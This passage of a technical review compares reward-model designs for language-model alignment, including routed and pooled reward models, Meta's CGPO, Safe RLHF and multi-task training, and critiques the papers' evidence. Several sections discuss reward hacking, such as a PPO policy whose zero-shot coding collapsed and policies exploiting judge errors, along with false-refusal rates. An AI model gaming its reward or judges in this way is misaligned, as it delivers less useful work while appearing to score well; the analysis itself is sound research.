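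Dividing reward models by domain also does not address disagreement *within* a domain. Zhou and Li wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of those answers, for example by asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. The best of the 24 reward models they tested chose correctly in 70% of pairs. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences specific to one user, the strongest model scored below 76% in every domain.

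### The comparison nobody has quite made

A fair test would train one general model and a set of specialists on the same preference pairs, with the same total number of parameters, and compare them domain by domain. The benchmark results above don't provide this comparison because the models differ in size, base model and data.

Malik and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, by training reward models under controlled conditions on two general-purpose collections of preference pairs. The Skywork collection helped most with focus and safety, and the Tülu collection with factuality. Combining the two gave a better average than either one alone on every base model. This is only weak evidence for pooling, because the combined set was also larger and neither collection was limited to a single domain.

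Another of their results favours specialised reward models. In mathematics, the choice of base model mattered far more than the preference data, and reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones ten times their size built on Llama and Tülu models. A developer who trains separate reward models can choose a suitable base for each task, whereas a pooled model has only one.

Reward models also carry what they learn in one domain into others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes models that learned to prefer harmful answers after training on just 1,000 pairs from a single domain. After training on medical pairs, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs, 86% of career pairs and 55% of relationship pairs. Such transfer makes pooling useful when data is scarce and the labels are good. But bad labels in one dataset can distort a shared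 model's scores on every task, while separate models would limit the errors to the task with the bad labels.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Pooled and routed rewards are not the only options. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a small network to set a blend's weights for each prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them as

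R(x, a) = Σ g_i(x) · (r_i(x, a) − λ_i · r_verbosity(x, a))

Here r_i is the predicted rating on objective i, and g_i(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The subtraction corrects for a bias towards long answers, which non-negative weights can't cancel because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

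Training had two stages. The first stage added a linear layer to an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, and trained only that layer to predict the 19 ratings. The second stage froze the layer too and trained only the weighting network, called a *gate*, on ordinary preference pairs. The gate needs no task labels. The formal argument gave two prompts that no single weight can handle. A gate could rank both pairs correctly by giving safety a weight of 0.8 on the harmful prompt and 0.1 on the harmless one.

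ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easy chat. Wang and colleagues credit the overall gain to ArmoRM's design, including its gate. But the full model also learned from extra ratings and pairs, and they report no version with the same data and fixed weights in place of the gate, so their comparison can't isolate the gate's effect.

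ArmoRM was also designed to let people see why a response scored well. Its 19 ratings help with this, but the gate complicates the final score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the inner workings of reward models, can't represent that score as a single direction in the network's internal space, because the direction shifts with the prompt. It instead uses an average over the objectives, with a warning that this is an approximation.

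### Choosing a reward model during training

ArmoRM learns its weights before policy training starts. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead learns which reward model to use while the policy trains. It treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a player must find the best-paying slot machine while spending money on each try.

LASeR has four reward models of 7 billion parameters. For every batch of prompts, it averages the policy's internal representations of the prompts into a vector c and picks the reward model k with the highest value of

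c·θ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c)

The first term is model k's expected payoff on prompts like these, estimated from past batches. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as LASeR uses model k on similar prompts. The chosen model scores 30 responses per prompt, and LASeR trains the policy on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement-learning step. LASeR then updates its estimate for model k, using the negative of the training loss as the payoff.

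Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in this way and averaged its accuracy over three tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Source of the preference pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 71.8% |
| All four models, scores averaged | 73.7% |
| One model per prompt, chosen by a trained classifier | 74.6% |
| One model per batch, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| The model with the best RewardBench score | 74.9% |
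| Pairs on which the four models agreed most | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

In open-ended conversation, a GPT-4o judge preferred the policy trained with LASeR to the one trained with the top-ranked reward model 56% of the time. Training with LASeR also took about half as long as training with score averaging, because LASeR runs one reward model at a time.

In the table, however, the classifier that had learned from RewardBench which model judges which prompts best did no better than random choice. LASeR's payoff also does not check whether the preferences are right. A low training loss means that the policy easily learned to separate preferred from rejected responses, and a reward model that consistently favored longer answers might be very easy to learn from.

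Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, retested LASeR with four newer reward models. It did worse than the best single reward model on all five benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, it scored 60.5%, compared with 61.9% for the best single model. Wu and Lu found that LASeR's selection rule often settled on one reward model after a few batches and stopped selecting the others.

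BayesianRouter chooses a reward model for each pair of responses. It first learns from about 50,000 labeled pairs which reward model tends to be right on which kind of pair. During policy training, it keeps a probability distribution over each model's usefulness, samples from each one and uses the model with the highest draw, so models whose usefulness is uncertain still get tried. The feedback during training still comes from the DPO loss, but the labeled pairs give the router a starting point that reflects correctness. In its authors' experiments, it beat the best single reward model on all five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

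Wu and Lu also measured how often the router, before any online learning, picked a reward model that judged the pair correctly. On new pairs from a dataset it had trained on, it scored 90.3%, and the best single model 81.4%. On RewardBench 2, which it had not seen, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%. The breakdown by domain allows a comparison with simple fixed routing, which would use whichever of the four models is best in each domain:

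| Domain | Best single model overall | Best model for the domain | Learned router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Precise instructions | 68.4% | 70.9% | 65.6% |
| Math | 81.2% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Safety | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Focus | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Unweighted average | 85.1% | 87.7% | 85.1% |

All of these percentages are on the high side because Wu and Lu removed pairs that every model got wrong. The middle column also assumes perfect domain labels and uses the model that turned out to be best in each domain. Even so, a lookup table with one reward model per domain would have beaten the learned router in four of the five domains. When developers already know which domain their prompts come from, a learned router has to improve on that table to justify its complexity.

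### What accuracy predicts about training

A reward model's accuracy predicts its performance much better in some uses than in others. It is a good predictor for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a policy generates N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

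Accuracy on pairs doesn't fully measure how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, because scoring a single bad response too highly is enough to make it pick the wrong one. Zhou and Li tested two ways of getting scores from the same Qwen model. Both ranked 60.75% of chat pairs correctly, but one picked the best of four responses 40.5% of the time and the other 36.9%.

The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B, with proximal policy optimization. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. Using a specialist reward model that is a few points more accurate than a general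 one may therefore not improve the trained policy.

The exceptions were reward models from a different lineage than the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from Llama's instruction-tuned version and the policy from Tülu, even with reward models at the top of the benchmark. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different distribution of prompts. This weakens the argument for picking the best base model for each task, since a strong mathematics reward model built on Qwen might work poorly for training a Llama policy. Wu and Lu improved a Llama policy using a pool of Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but they trained with DPO, so the drop may depend on the algorithm.

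A high score for a response also doesn't guarantee that training on it will help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned chat models on harmless datasets and measured how often attacks got harmful answers out of them. After Llama 3 was trained on one science and engineering dataset, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. When the answers in that dataset were automatically rewritten as clearly itemised text before training, the rate was 32%. Leading reward models often scored such rewritten answers lower than the originals. The study used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but a reward model used to filter training data could discard the safer version.

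Finally, a test on fixed pairs can't show how well a reward model will judge responses from later in training, because the policy will have changed by then. Meta collected new comparisons for Llama 2 every week, using responses from its latest models, to keep its reward models accurate.

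## Training runs that compare a single reward with task-specific rewards and judges

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of what policy a reward model will produce, so a more direct test is to train the same starting model under different reward designs and compare the results. Meta ran such a comparison on a 70-billion-parameter model when it introduced CGPO.

### Meta's comparison

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.0 70B on example answers, then warmed it up with 3,000 DPO steps on the same preference pairs they used for their reward models. One baseline continued DPO to 14,000 steps. The other started from the warm-up model and used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a pooled reward model. The CGPO runs also started from the warm-up model, but used three reward models, for helpfulness, engagement and safety, along with each task's judges. PPO and CGPO both ran for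 600 steps on the same prompt sets, with a batch size of 1,024.

The CGPO runs used three optimizers. CRPG makes each response more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the batch average. CRRAFT trains only on the best acceptable response to each prompt. CODPO is a form of DPO that usually pairs the best acceptable response with the worst rejected one.

All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better in the last two rows. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. A "zero-shot" prompt contains only the problem, and a "four-shot" prompt also contains four worked examples.

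| Test | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user questions) | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
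| MBPP, zero-shot | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four-shot | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

CRPG and CRRAFT both beat PPO on the two chat tests, CRRAFT by a wide margin. PPO, which used a pooled reward model, was more competitive on other tests. It scored within two points of CRPG on MATH and IFEval and tied with it on four-shot MBPP. The two also tied at 0.81 on predicted engagement.

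No version of CGPO was best on every measure. CRPG had the best coding scores but the most safety violations. CRRAFT led on chat but did worse than PPO on four-shot MBPP and on engagement, where it scored 0.72. Xu and colleagues write that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform both baselines on all benchmarks, but their table contradicts this. CODPO had the fewest violations, but it refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts and followed precise instructions less reliably than the warm-up model.

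In the safety results, CRPG had fewer false refusals than PPO (4% versus 12%) but more violations (5% versus 3%), which could simply mean that the policy had become more willing to answer. CRRAFT's violation rate was one percentage point lower than PPO's at the same false refusal rate, which is a better sign but a very small difference. Meta also measured both rates with classifiers much like the judges used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit a judge's errors might also score well on the test.

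The abstract of the original 2024 version reports a 7.4% gain over PPO on AlpacaEval 2, which does not match the table, where CRPG gains 1.1 points and CRRAFT gains 18.4. The abstract's other figures are differences in points between PPO and whichever version of CGPO did best on that test, such as 12.5 on Arena-Hard for CRRAFT and 2 on MATH for CRPG. CRRAFT's *relative* gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 74%, so 7.4% could be a misplaced decimal point, though that is a guess.

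### Too many differences at once

The PPO run differs from the CGPO runs in its reward model, its lack of judges and its optimizer. The optimizer alone can make a large difference. CRPG, CRRAFT and CODPO used the same prompts, reward models and judges, yet in the table their AlpacaEval scores range from 18.1 to 43.2 and their false refusal rates from 4% to 24%. PPO's results fall inside both ranges. If Meta had tested only CODPO, the reward models and judges would have seemed to make chat worse.

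CGPO also tailored its settings to each task. It sampled more responses per prompt and set a looser limit on KL divergence from the starting model for mathematics, coding and instruction following, where the judges are precise, than for general chat. These choices may well be sensible, but a developer could also make them with a pooled reward model if the prompts had task labels.

The judges also used information that the PPO run lacked. The mathematics judge had the correct answers, the coding judge had unit tests, and the factuality judge had reference answers for trivia and school science questions. PPO trained on the same questions, but its reward model scored responses without this information. Part of CGPO's advantage on these tasks therefore comes from access to reference answers and tests. A fairer baseline would have given PPO a verifier's reward for mathematics and code and the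 pooled reward model's score for everything else.

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so CRPG's five-point lead over PPO in the four-shot version is about eight problems. The gaps on Arena-Hard are more reliable, since Meta's error ranges for PPO, CRPG and CRRAFT do not overlap. But those ranges cover only uncertainty in the test, and retraining with a different random seed could shift the scores further.

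### PPO's collapse on coding

PPO almost completely failed at zero-shot coding, solving only one of HumanEval's 164 problems (0.6%). Xu and colleagues tested the policies every ten steps and saw PPO's scores fall during training, which they call severe reward hacking.

With four examples in the prompt, however, the same policy solved 66% of HumanEval and 62% of MBPP. Its MBPP score equals CRPG's and is five points above the warm-up model's, so the policy had not forgotten how to program. The most likely explanation, inferred from the scores, is that PPO's policy stopped presenting its code in a form that the test could extract and run. Worked examples would show it the expected form.

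Before reinforcement learning, the warm-up model solved 70% of HumanEval with four examples in the prompt but only 15% with none, so a lack of skill can't explain most of its zero-shot failures either. DPO raised the zero-shot score to 59% without any judge, while the four-shot score stayed at 70%. CGPO's coding judge is as strict about format as its mathematics judge and runs only code in a formatted block. CRPG's four-shot score rose by just one point, so its zero-shot rise from 15% to 76% may come largely from learning to format answers.

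Alternatively, PPO's policy might have learned to write long, impressive-looking but wrong programs, like the list of false cubes that Meta's reward model preferred, and the worked examples might have restored its earlier behavior. But careless programs should still solve some of the easiest problems, and PPO solved almost none. Reading a few dozen failed responses would show which explanation is right.

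The value of the judges depends on whether PPO's programs were wrong or merely in the wrong place. Preventing the collapse requires unit tests if the programs were wrong, but a one-line check for a code block might have been enough if they were only misplaced. Either way the failure counts as reward hacking, because the reward model kept rewarding responses that had become less useful. But broken code is much worse for users than working code in an odd format.

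### What the judges did, and what routing did

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of judges separately from that of routing by removing all the judges, keeping the three reward models and the CRPG optimizer, and training again for 600 steps. After about 180 steps, zero-shot coding scores fell sharply, much as they had with PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the four-shot coding tests still rose, but by less than with judges.

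This run collapsed even though routing was in place throughout, so the judges must have prevented the collapse in the full version. The helpfulness reward model scored the coding responses here and had never trained on the safety or engagement pairs, so the collapse seen with PPO doesn't require mixing those pairs into a pooled reward model.

The table shows the zero-shot HumanEval results by reward design.

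| | Without judges | With judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 0.6% (PPO) | Not run |
| Routed reward models | Sharp fall after about 180 steps (CRPG) | 76% (CRPG) |

The comparison lacks a run that combines a pooled reward model with judges. If that run matched the full version of CGPO, a developer could use judges without separate reward models. If it did worse, the gap would show how much routing to separate reward models adds when judges are already in use. Using CRPG for both this run and one with a pooled reward model and no judges would also remove optimizer differences from the comparison.

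The published results of the CGPO experiment without judges cover mathematics and coding, where rule-based judges can check responses against answers or unit tests. They don't cover chat quality, safety violations or false refusals, so the contribution of the language-model judges remains unknown. Meta removed all the judges together, so it is also unclear whether the factuality or false-refusal judges affected coding.

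This was also not a demanding test of routing, since the helpfulness reward model was used for every task except engagement and harmful prompts. A dedicated reward model for code might have resisted the collapse better. The gains on Arena-Hard could just as easily come from the optimizer, the judges or the settings for each task as from routing.

Xu and colleagues also started CRPG from the fully trained DPO baseline instead of the warm-up model. This run began with higher scores, but its helpfulness and its results on MATH, school science and four-shot coding fell late in training, even though the judges were active. Xu and colleagues suggest that long DPO training leaves a policy less able to explore different responses. On everything except GSM8K, starting from the brief warm-up gave better results than starting straight from supervised fine-tuning.

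### All-or-nothing verdicts

CGPO withholds the whole reward from a response that fails any judge, and Meta did not compare this rule with a less strict one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) tests a related choice on math problems with up to three added constraints on the answer. It compares two versions of GRPO with a new method, POLPO. Judging by their names, GRPO–All rewards a response only if it passes every verifier, and GRPO–Rate rewards it in proportion to the share it passes.

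| Setting | GRPO–All | GRPO–Rate | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 20.2% | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| With extended reasoning | 22.6% | 30.7% | 33.8% |

These are joint scores for the answer and the constraints. Without extended reasoning, the three methods are nearly level. The percentages are consistent with a test of 420 problems, on which GRPO–All's lead over GRPO–Rate would be four problems. With extended reasoning, GRPO–All falls eight points behind. One plausible reason is that under a strict rule, every response fails in many groups, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. This is less of a problem for CGPO's CRPG, which compares each response with the average of the whole batch, including other prompts. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about strict rules under GRPO than a direct test of CGPO.

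### A reward and a cost on every prompt

Developers can keep separate scores for separate qualities without routing. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues gave every response, whatever the prompt, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. Training maximised the average reward and used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

A limit of this kind needs a meaningful zero point, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model lacks. Annotators therefore labeled each response as harmful or harmless and also ranked the responses in pairs. To the usual loss on pairs, Dai and colleagues added the term

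−log sigmoid(s · C(x, a)), with s = +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one

Here C is the cost, and the term pushes it above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. A cost of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. Training reduced harm much less when it used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier instead of this cost. A classifier only has to separate harmful from harmless responses, whereas the cost model also learns from the pairs which of two harmful responses is worse. Its cost can therefore guide the policy toward less harmful responses before the policy has produced a fully safe one.

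The main test compared the learned multiplier with a blended reward,

R(x, a) − ν · C(x, a)

where ν is a fixed weight. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a version of the first Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions, and GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with the starting model's. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν. At 0.01 and 0.5, and again at 5, 10 and 100, the policy improved on one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but their gains were still smaller than those of Safe RLHF.

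This is somewhat surprising, since in theory a KL penalty makes fixed weights as good as learned ones if they equal the multipliers' final values. The best weight may have been between the values Dai and colleagues tried, for instance between 1 and 2. Alternatively, the order of training may matter. A multiplier can be large while the policy is still harmful and shrink once it is safe, and no constant weight can reproduce that schedule in a run of limited length. Dai and colleagues favor this second explanation. Repeating the run with ν fixed at the multiplier's final value would show whether they are right.

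Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. Helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess) when people judged it and by 245 when GPT-4 did. These figures show that the whole procedure works, but the improvement can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round also added newly labeled data, and from the second round the prompts included attacks that researchers wrote to expose weaknesses.

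The evaluation prompts came from 14 categories of harm, public datasets and those attacks. They are a weak test of how the model handles harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, like "How to kill the lights", where applying a cost to every prompt is most likely to cause false refusals. Safe RLHF is good evidence that an adjustable weight can beat a fixed one, but it doesn't show whether routing would do better still.

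### One preference label or two

Dai and colleagues also compared their method with a different kind of single reward, for which annotators weighed helpfulness against harm themselves and gave one overall preference for each pair of responses. The labels therefore already contain the trade-off, which distinguishes this reward from a blend with explicit weights and from a reward model pooled from several tasks.

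Annotators found it harder to give one overall preference than to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved fewer than 80% of the overall judgments but at least 90% of the separate ones. PPO training on the overall preferences made the policy more helpful, but reduced harm far less than Safe RLHF did.

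In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a larger dataset and three starting models, all fine-tuned from versions of Llama. The research teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows how often each trained policy beat its starting model.

| Starting model and quality | Older dataset, two labels | New dataset, one label | New dataset, two labels |
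|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1, helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca1, harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2, helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca2, harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3, helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Alpaca3, harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

On the new dataset, two labels beat one in all six rows, by 0.4 to 5.9 points, but the single label did much better on harmlessness than the earlier experiment would suggest. The choice of dataset mattered more. With two labels in both cases, the new data beat the older data by 2.8 to 30.2 points, and even with one label it did better in every row. Ji and colleagues had people and an AI system annotate together, which they say made the labels more consistent. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from better labels than from a second set.

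Both studies changed the training algorithm along with the labels. The policies with one label maximised a single reward, while those with two used a reward, a cost and a multiplier. A run that trained on both sets of labels but combined them with a well-chosen fixed weight would show how much of the advantage comes from the labels.

### Choosing how to judge each open-ended prompt

The experiments with CGPO and Safe RLHF used models and methods from 2023 and 2024. More recent projects often assume that a verifier should score mathematics, and focus on how best to score tasks that have no verifier. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) uses two ways of judging responses to open-ended prompts, and routes each prompt to one of them. A *holistic* judgment of style, coherence and interest suits a story. A travel plan is better judged with a *rubric*, a list of requirements such as the budget and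 the dates that a judge can check one by one.

Their judge is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of grading by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It reads the prompt, chooses one of the two approaches and writes the criteria. It then scores every response to that prompt from 0 to 1 under the same criteria, which keeps the scores comparable within the group. Verifiers score mathematics and instruction following.

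CARE-RL trains on instruction following, chat and mathematics, in that order, with 8,000 prompts for each. Later stages could undo what earlier ones taught, so the second part of the method records the main directions in which each stage changed the model's parameters. In later stages, it multiplies the part of an update that moves along one of these directions by 1.2 and the part that moves against it by 0.2, leaving the rest of the update unchanged.

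With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, CARE-RL averaged 50.7 over eight tests of mathematics, chat and instruction following. The strongest competing method, MOPD, averaged 49.8. It repairs losses after each stage by training the policy to imitate its own best earlier versions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 47.9 and 46.9. Zhang and colleagues then removed each part of CARE-RL in turn, using Qwen3-4B:

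| Version | Math | Chat | Instruction following | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| Protected updates only | 63.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| Routed judge only | 62.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 | 49.4 |
| Both | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 50.7 |

The routed judge raised the chat score by 2.9 points without protected updates and by 3.4 points with them. It had little effect on the other two tasks, as expected, since it scores only chat. Both gains are larger than the standard deviation of a little over one point that Zhang and colleagues report for chat scores. But that figure reflects differences between four sampled responses to each prompt, and they trained with one random seed, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. Without the routed judge, CARE-RL scores 49.5, slightly below MOPD's 49.8, so its lead over the best competitor depends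 on the judge.

Protecting earlier skills also helped, separately from the choice of rewards. Without this protection, when training ended with mathematics, the policy scored 39.8 on creative writing, down from 45.0 before any reinforcement learning. CARE-RL, which includes the protection, scored 49.2. Both runs gave each task a suitable reward, but that alone did not stop the tasks from interfering with one another.

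It is less clear that *routing* made the judge better. In the versions without the routed judge, an ordinary Qwen3-8B scored the responses directly. That judge lacked the choice between two approaches, but it also lacked the fine-tuning on DeepSeek's grading, and either could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often various judges gave the right verdict on three benchmarks:

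| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 64.7% | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| Always holistic | 69.8% | 62.7% | 69.5% |
| Always rubric | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| Routed, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 85.1% | 81.8% |
| Routed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.0% | 86.7% | 84.2% |

They attribute the gain from the third row to the fourth to choosing an approach for each prompt, but a quick calculation makes this doubtful. If the holistic and rubric judges made their mistakes on JudgeBench independently, both would be wrong on 0.373 × 0.321, or about 12%, of the items. A router that picked a correct judge whenever there was one would then score 88%, so the routed judge's 85.1% would require almost perfect choices. In practice, two approaches run by the same model probably share many mistakes, which lowers the maximum score further.

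Much of the gain more likely comes from fine-tuning, especially since the small judge scores within four points of its much larger teacher on every benchmark. To test this, researchers could fine-tune two judges on the same amount of DeepSeek's grading, one that always uses a rubric and one that always judges holistically, and then train a policy with each.

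## Experiments on training many tasks in one model

Task-specific rewards determine how to score each response, but all the tasks still update the same parameters, so training on mathematics can make a policy worse at chat even if both rewards are accurate. Researchers call this *interference*. They usually measure it by comparing the multi-task model with specialists, which are copies of the same starting model, each trained on one task.

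Developers who want a single model for all tasks can train it jointly, with prompts from every task in each batch, or sequentially, finishing one task before starting the next. They can also train a separate model for each task and then merge the models.

### Joint training compared with five specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint training with merged specialists. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on 14 million examples, and uses GRPO to train copies of this model on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and "agent" tasks, which require using tools over several turns. Each domain had its own verifier. The specialists trained for 400 steps each and the joint model for 1,000. The merged model in the table was trained to imitate the specialists, a method called *distillation*.

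| Test | Before RL | Specialist in that domain | Merged specialists | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (math) | 56.04 | 77.66 | 80.57 | 81.20 |
| AIME'25 (math) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 74.48 | 73.39 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.31 | 63.21 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.00 | 58.86 | 58.86 | 56.57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.25 | 7.18 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 55.18 | 53.62 |
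| IFEval (instructions) | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.90 | 93.53 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 59.18 | 61.22 |
| BFCL v3 (agent) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 61.37 | 60.74 |
| Average | 47.96 | 60.18 | 61.57 | 61.18 |

The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests. It did worse on both coding tests, though the gap on LiveCodeBench v6 is consistent with a difference of four problems out of 175. Some skills carried over between domains. The mathematics specialist scored 58.46 on GPQA-Diamond, well above the science specialist, and training only on instruction following raised the AIME'24 score from 56.04 to 67.81.

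Joint training took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the combined total for training the five specialists (15,779) and distilling them (1,452). It used less compute because it ran for 1,000 steps, while the specialists ran for 2,000 in total. When each specialist trained for only 200 steps, the merged model averaged 57.03, about four points below the joint model. But specialists can train at the same time on separate hardware, so a developer with enough GPUs may finish sooner by training them separately.

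The two models differed more on individual problems than the averages suggest. AIME'25 has 30 problems, and the joint model and the mathematics specialist each attempted every one 64 times. According to the results table, the joint model did better on 12 problems, worse on 9 and equally well on 9, although the paper's text gives different counts. The whole average gain comes from four problems, on which the joint model's success rate was 21 to 50 percentage points higher than the specialist's. On the other 26, it did slightly worse on average.

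The main drawback of joint training appeared when the models judged their own solutions. Asked whether the reasoning supported a correct answer, the joint model scored 58.1 on average, compared with 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning and 81.0 for the distilled model. On IFEval it scored 27.5. However, *To Mix or To Merge* counts a missing or badly formatted verdict as "insufficient". The joint model followed the instructions in about 93% of its IFEval responses, so a judge that never produced a readable verdict would be right only about the other 7% and score about 7. Formatting failures could therefore explain part of the drop, and counting the unreadable verdicts would show how much.

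Fixed rules set all five rewards to 0 or 1. No reward model scored chat and no reward covered safety, so the experiment did not test trade-offs between correctness and a pleasing style, or between helpfulness and refusal. It is therefore good evidence that one model can be trained on several tasks with verifiers, but weak evidence about mixtures like Meta's, which also include chat, engagement and harmful prompts.

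### Combining the specialists

*Weight merging* combines specialists without further training. Since they all start from the same model, with parameters θ_0, the effect of each specialist's training is a change θ_k − θ_0. The merged model adds up these changes, multiplied by a factor λ:

θ = θ_0 + λ[(θ_1 − θ_0) + … + (θ_5 − θ_0)]

A plain average of the five specialists sets λ to 1/5, which keeps only a fifth of each change. In *To Mix or To Merge*, this method's mean score on the nine tests was 53.74. *Task arithmetic*, which lets the developer choose λ, reached 60.22. *TIES-merging* discards small changes, chooses one direction for each parameter and combines only the changes in that direction. It reached 61.00, within 0.6 points of distillation.

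Merging can improve performance in one domain while reducing it in another. TIES-merging the mathematics and coding specialists raised the AIME'24 score from 77.66 to 80.29 but lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.00 to 60.42. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw effect" and gives it as a reason to use distillation instead.

In *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, the model in training is the student and the specialists are its teachers. The student writes a response, and the prompt's task label determines which teacher evaluates it. As *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes, the teacher processes the whole response in a single pass and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). Training then reduces the average of

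log(π_student(token) / π_teacher(token))

over the student's own tokens, which is an estimate of the KL divergence between student and teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the log ratio is 1.61 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the ratio is negative and the token becomes more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO with a verifier gives one mark for the whole response.

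The *off-policy* version fine-tunes the student on responses that the teachers wrote. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains that this avoids generating new responses from the student, but teaches it only in situations that its teachers reached. A student that makes a mistake its teachers never make gets no example of how to recover. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the off-policy version averaged 60.53 and the on-policy version 61.57.

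A one-point difference is small, and later papers disagree about how far it generalises. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy version and weight merging recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) warns that weight merging is less reliable on large language models, and uses it only to give the student a better starting point.

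On-policy distillation can also fail when the teachers went through different kinds of training. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that the student may not recover some of their abilities in this case. The teacher's feedback covers only what the student generates, so the student may never learn an approach it never generates. The paper's remedy is to merge the specialist teachers equally at the start, then add more of a specialist's parameter change during distillation whenever the student lags in that specialist's domain.

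### Mathematics and chat in the same batch

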